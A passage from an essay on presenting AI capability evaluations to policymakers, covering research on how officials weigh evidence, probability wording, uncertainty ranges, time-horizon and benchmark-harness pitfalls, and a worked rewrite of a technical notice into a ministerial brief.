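3. What power does the official have, and under which law?
4. What are the options, including doing nothing?
5. What new result would change the choice?

Suppose an agency circulates a report that a new model solved 35% of a set of cyber tasks. An official who buys software would want to know how often the model fails at the department's own work. An export official would ask whether foreign models can already solve the same tasks, and someone protecting the power grid would ask when attackers will have a model this capable. None of them can act on the score alone, and few have the time or training to work out the answers themselves, so the report will probably go unused. The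 finding must also fit the official's timetable and legal powers. An official with no power to delay a model could still warn network operators, but a report that discussed only delay would be little help.

Policy researchers usually leave out a programme's cost and political context. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, used an AI model to code almost 16,000 policy research documents, a method they admit may be unreliable. About 88% of the documents described how the researchers had evaluated a programme, but only about 30% gave its cost and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context.

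They also ran an experiment with 1,713 US local government employees in November 2025. Participants compared pairs of invented programmes and chose which, if any, to recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the descriptions.

| Difference in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 |
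| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 (could be chance) |

Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, and the programmes dealt with housing, crime and staff burnout, so the exact figures may not carry over to AI. The pattern is still worrying, and participants rated programmes with large effects as better evidenced even when the methods were the same. An official who reads that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research may not discount the figure for weak evidence, even if a later paragraph explains the weakness. It is safer to show the uncertainty in the figure itself, for example by writing "between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast, depending on the assumptions".

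### Words for probabilities

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines phrases about probability numerically, so that "very likely" means above 90% and "unlikely" means below 33%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. They showed people eight sentences from IPCC reports, in 17 languages, and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

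Budescu (2016) found in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in every sample took the IPCC's probability phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC does. This rose to 40% when they saw the numbers, so most people still misread the phrases. Budescu blames this partly on the IPCC's definitions, which are more extreme than ordinary usage. He would change the definitions, always print a numerical range beside the phrase, and let scientists narrow the range when their evidence allows.

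One of the IPCC's drafting authors saw no reason to change the descriptions, telling Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had seriously objected. The experiment tested the public rather than officials, who may well do better. But people who misread a phrase usually don't know it, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood. Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did.

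A misreading of this size could reverse a decision. In the earlier example, a precaution that cost 15 units and averted a loss of 100 was worth taking if the probability of the loss was above 15%. If an adviser writes "very unlikely" and means 5%, but the minister takes it to mean 20%, the minister will pay 15 units for a precaution worth only 5.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Advisers may leave out the margin of error because they fear looking unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this fear with 5,780 people. In one, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement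 that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was shown, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence describing the uncertainty in words. The small drop for the range could have been chance, but across the four online experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for verbal statements. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. The pattern held for migration statistics, a contested subject, regardless of participants' existing views on immigration. In a test on the BBC News website, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The test found no loss of trust.

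In the experiments, adding only the word "estimated" did not make a figure seem less certain. Halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. So a writer should give a best estimate and a range, then explain what the range means for the choice. For a capability score, the explanation might be "The range includes the level at which we agreed to act."

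### Making size count

Toma and Bell studied whether officials respond to how much a programme achieves. Participants from 22 US agencies saw descriptions of six invented programmes and stated the most they would pay for each from their department's budget. The descriptions varied in how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it affected the final outcome or only a step towards it.

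Officials' valuations of programmes rose by only 0.33% for each 1% increase in impact, according to *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a US government summary from the Office of Evaluation Sciences covering 192 participants. This ratio, the elasticity, would be 1 if officials valued programmes in proportion to their impact. The summary describes the result as a 33% rise in value when impact doubles. If the elasticity is constant, the rise is about 26%, and a programme with ten times the impact seems only about twice as valuable.

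Two changes in presentation made participants' valuations more sensitive to a programme's impact. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and converting total cost into annual cost per person affected raised it by 0.20. With programmes side by side, participants would value a programme with ten times the impact nearly four times as highly. Some of the original insensitivity may have been reasonable, because an official can value launching a programme whatever its size. But the cost conversion gave participants no new information, so they had evidently found the original figures hard to use. An AI evaluator could similarly show a model's score beside its predecessor's score and the score of people working without AI.

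Other choices of format change opinions without making the facts clearer. In one scenario used by Spohn and colleagues, a city had an eviction rate of 6%. A fall to 4.5% can be reported as a fall of 1.5 percentage points, 25% or half a standard deviation. Participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than in either of the other forms.

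### "Sixteen hours"

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This refers to how long a skilled person would take to do the work, but it is easy to misread as how long the model can work alone.

The horizon also refers to a 50% chance of success, and trying again may not help much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore solve at most about two-thirds of these tasks, whereas five attempts would solve about 97% of them if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

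A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and it compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the same ratio held for Mythos, a horizon of 16 hours for software work would correspond to 10 to 24 minutes for using a computer by sight.

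Finally, the estimate is imprecise. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

A more useful sentence would be "We estimate that the model succeeds about half the time at self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer two working days, and our tests cannot reliably measure its performance on longer tasks." An official deciding whether to let the model run a department's systems overnight would still need to test it on those systems.

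### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to discover the rules and goals for itself. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's published scores on it were 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations.

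ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, of which these are three:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores therefore also came from different effort settings. Astra still did much better in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

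The opening of OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement gave the 99.9% score without naming the harness. Many outlets then compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made the same comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

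OpenAI had a reasonable case for its own set-up. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first with the official harness. Both customers and attackers can use the two settings. An official comparing companies should use GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7%, while one worried about what the model could do for a skilled user should use the 99.9% it scored with a custom adapter. Both results fit in one sentence, as in Buntz's (2026) headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Neither score shows how the model would do outside such games, which ARC Prize says lack the complexity of the real world.

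### How two public reports state their findings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates risks that have already caused documented harm from those that are uncertain but could be severe, and identifies gaps in the evidence. The experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that the advisory panel, with representatives of 30 countries, gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any regulatory approach.

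This restraint lets governments that disagree about regulation accept the same account of the facts. But someone in each government then has to connect the findings to that government's own choices, which is the task Toma and Bell's participants found hardest.

The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also put his name to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a very different paper from September 2026 that lists actions policymakers "should urgently prioritize", including embedded auditors and a speed limit on capabilities. Its summary refers to "preliminary evidence" and what "some experts think" but gives no probabilities, so a minister cannot tell how likely its many contributors think an intelligence explosion is. A CSET workshop report on the same subject addresses disagreement more directly, stating that experts differ on how likely extreme scenarios are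 and that the possibility warrants preparation now. This shows officials that the case for preparing does not depend on settling the dispute.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes narrower claims and puts numbers on most of them. It explains that testers normally ran each task ten times per model, that the results may understate what models can do, and that the report is not a forecast. It also withholds details of dangerous tasks and mostly combines results instead of comparing named models. These choices are sensible for security, but they prevent outsiders from checking much of the report.

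The report's own executive summary leaves out some qualifications that appear in the body. The summary says that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every eight months, but the body calls eight months an estimated upper bound. The true doubling time may be shorter, so anyone using the summary to set an early trigger could set it too late. The summary also says models beat experts by up to 60% on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, which is a relative difference. In biology, experts scored 38%, so a 60% lead means the models scored about 61%, or 23 percentage points higher.

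A press report changed the meaning of another figure. AISI found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely". Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, while likelihood is the share of all attempts that succeed, so the two statements can differ greatly.

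| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI, at 4.7 times the odds | How many times more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 |

AISI's sentence gives neither group's success rate, so a reader cannot tell which row applies. Stating both rates would have prevented the mistake and given officials a better idea of the danger. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the report as "putting hard numbers" behind the debate. The numbers are useful, but many are less certain than that phrase suggests. The report also covers models only up to October 2025, before Mythos.

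### A technical notice rewritten

Imagine a country whose law lets a minister delay a model's release by up to 30 days. Its developers have agreed to limit any model that can solve half of a set of expert cyber tasks to vetted customers. The minister receives this notice:

> Model M finished pre-training at an estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP (±30%). In pre-release evaluation, it solved 7 of 20 expert-level cyber tasks (35%; 95% CI 15–59%), and its predecessor solved 3 of 20. The difference is not statistically significant. Evaluators had limited time for elicitation, and in 5 of the 13 failures the model used up its token budget. General release is scheduled for 20 March. Further evaluation may be warranted.

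With some further work by her staff, the notice could become this brief:

> You must decide by 13 March whether to delay the public release of Model M, planned for 20 March. You can delay it by up to 30 days but cannot forbid it. Model M may be able to break into well-defended networks. It solved 7 of 20 expert tasks, and its predecessor solved 3. Developers have agreed to restrict any model that can solve half. We put the chance that Model M is over that line at about 25% (range 10% to 45%), but this is a judgement, because 20 tasks are too few to settle it. The main dissent is from one of our two testers, who puts the chance at 60%. Five of the model's failures came when it ran out of computing time, and solving those five would have raised its score to 12 out of 20. We would retest it by 1 April with 100 tasks and more computing time. If it solves fewer than 40, we see no case for further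 delay. If it solves 50 or more, the agreed restrictions apply. A score in between would leave the question open. You have three options. The first is not to delay, which costs the developer nothing, but attackers could start using the model on 20 March if it is over the line. The second is to delay by 14 days and retest, which would give us the result before release. The developer says this would cost it $30 million. The third is to delay by 30 days and retest, which would give network operators 16 more days to prepare than the second option. The developer says this would cost it $64 million.

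The release date has moved from near the end to the first line because it determines how much time the minister has. The size of the training run is no longer included. Officials looked at the model because of it, but it doesn't affect the choice, so it belongs in an annex. Even with a 30% error, the run was between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above a reporting threshold of 10^26.

The brief also leaves out "not statistically significant", which a busy reader could take to mean that the model is no more dangerous than the last one. With only 20 tasks, even a rise from 3 to 7 could be due to chance. The minister's choice depends on how the model compares with the agreed line of half the tasks, not with the last model, and the range of 15% to 59% includes that line. Because the minister needs to know how likely the model is to be over the line, the staff replaced the range with a probability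 and made clear that it is their own judgement.

The revision makes "Elicitation was time-limited" the main dissent and adds a number to show why it matters. It also replaces the vague suggestion of further evaluation with a test on a set date and specifies which results would change the choice. The staff set the cutoff at 40 because a score of 39 out of 100 would put the top of the 95% range just below half.

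The brief lists the same facts in the same order for each option so that the minister can compare them. It attributes the cost estimates to the developer, which has a reason to exaggerate them. The minister can also use these figures to work out how much damage a delay would have to prevent to be worthwhile. If there is a 25% chance that the model is over the line, the 14-day delay is worth its $30 million cost if acting on the retest would prevent more than about $120 million of damage from such a model. At the dissenter's 60%, the threshold is $50 million. On this calculation, which ignores errors in the retest and the cost of any later restrictions, the testers' disagreement affects the decision only if the likely damage is between those two amounts.

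### Where framing becomes advocacy

The brief arguably steers the minister too, because its writers chose which options to list and which comparison to put first. A minister who sees a cheap retest between two more extreme options may well pick it, and a longer list of options would only partly solve this problem. But the original notice also steered her, because it ended with a vague suggestion and gave no deadline, which made doing nothing the easiest choice.

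The experiments suggest how to distinguish informing officials from advocating. Showing programmes side by side made officials' judgements follow the facts more closely. Switching to percentage changes made large effects look more attractive without changing the facts. A writer who chooses the percentage because it sounds bigger is advocating, even if every word is true. One test is whether the writer would have used the same format for the opposite result. Agencies can make this easier to check by fixing the format before the results come in and by giving both the starting level and the change.

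Someone who favours a different option should find it fairly described in the brief. A tester who dissents should write the dissent, or at least approve it. The brief can cover political support under the options, since it affects what a minister can achieve, but that support must not affect the stated confidence in the finding.

Advocacy is legitimate when readers can recognise it. GovAI openly calls for action in its paper, and IFP makes many of its recommendations easier to act on by naming who should carry them out, such as Congress and BIS for export controls on chipmaking equipment. If the minister wants a recommendation from her own staff, they can put it in a separate, signed paragraph and state the value judgement behind it, for example that they would accept $30 million in costs to a company to avoid a one-in-four chance of exposing hospitals to a new kind of attack. She can then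 reject the recommendation without having to doubt the evidence.
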